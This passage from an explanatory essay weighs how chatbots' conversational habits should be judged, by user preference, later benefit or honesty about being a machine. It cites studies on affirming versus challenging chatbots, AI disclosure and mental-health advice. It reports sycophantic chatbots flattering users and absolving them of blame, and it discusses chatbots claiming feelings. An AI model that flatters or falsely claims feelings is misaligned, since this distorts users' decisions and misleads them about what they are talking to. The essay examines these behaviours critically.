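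People who talked to the affirming chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more willing to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had about the same effect as the affirming one. This comparison helps to interpret earlier experiments on sycophantic advice, which had no default version. Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026) reported that people in those experiments favored the affirming AI, although it made them less willing to apologize.

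However, feeling that you have learned something doesn't necessarily mean you will make a better decision. People may also write more when challenged because they have more to defend. Each person had only one conversation, always about relationships. Over a week, a chatbot that keeps arguing might become tiresome, or it might earn more trust. The experiment does show that a developer who selects for enjoyment would choose a different chatbot from one who selects for reflection.

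### Preference, benefit or honesty

The disagreement is about how to judge differences between the way chatbots and people talk. A developer could go by what users prefer immediately, what benefits them later, or whether the chatbot is honest about being a machine. These standards lead to different decisions about which differences to keep.

| How chatbots differ from people | Judged by immediate preference | Judged by later benefit | Judged by honesty about being a machine |
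|---|---|---|---|
| They ask too few clarifying questions when helping | Keep, if users favor a direct answer | Change where a wrong guess would be costly | Either is acceptable |
| They flatter and agree more | Keep | Change where it distorts a decision | Mostly undecided |
| They disclose that they are AI | Keep only where users don't mind | Keep where it prevents harm | Keep |
| They disclaim feelings | Depends on the user | Depends on the purpose | Keep, except in agreed fiction |

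Clarifying questions can lose when raters see only one reply from each model. In a pair from the preference data in *HumT DumT*, a user asks how to animate something when it comes into view "in cs". One model asks for more context, while the other explains how to do it with CSS, the language for styling web pages. Raters preferred the explanation, probably rightly, since CSS was a fairly safe guess. Someone who judges replies by how they later benefit the user would accept such guesses, but would want a chatbot to ask a question before advising a user to leave a job. A chatbot can give either kind of reply and still be honest about being a machine. Honesty affects only how it phrases the question, because "I'd love to know more about you" implies a feeling, unlike "Which job do you mean?"

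When a chatbot flatters users, what they prefer in the moment conflicts with what benefits them later. Honesty about being a machine doesn't resolve this conflict, because a chatbot can admit to being software and still tell a user that they did nothing wrong. An objection to that reply requires either a broader idea of honesty that covers what the chatbot claims about the world, or evidence of what happens afterward.

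Such evidence is hard to collect because the effects of advice about a marriage may take months to appear, while a developer can record a thumbs-up within seconds. Morrin and colleagues (2026) argue that mental health researchers should not rely on transcripts alone, but should also measure whether people become more certain of their beliefs, less open to counterevidence or less able to sleep. Lee cites a Korean government survey in which 17.8% of the 449 people who had used AI for mental health or counseling had already made a major decision on its advice, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship.

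Some US states already require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but disclosure may not weaken attachment. Dubé (2026), in *10 Questions to Fall in Love with A Chatbot*, showed 307 people ten answers, all written by a language model, from the dating profile of a possible partner labeled as human or AI. The label did not significantly affect how close people felt to the partner, but the quality of the answers and how human they seemed did. A developer who cares only about later benefit might conclude that frequent reminders aren't worth the interruption, but one who cares about honesty would still disclose, because users should know what they are talking to even if it doesn't change how they feel.

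The hardest case is when a chatbot claims to have a feeling and the claim helps the user. Suppose a lonely user sleeps better after a chatbot says "I'm glad you came back". The chatbot should keep saying it if the standard is immediate preference or later benefit, but not if the standard is honesty, unless the user has asked for a story or a rehearsal and knows that the feelings belong to a character. Outside fiction, honesty seems the better standard for now. Nobody has shown that claimed feelings help users more than plain kindness does, and a chatbot can offer much of the same support by saying "I'm here to help" and asking how the week has been.
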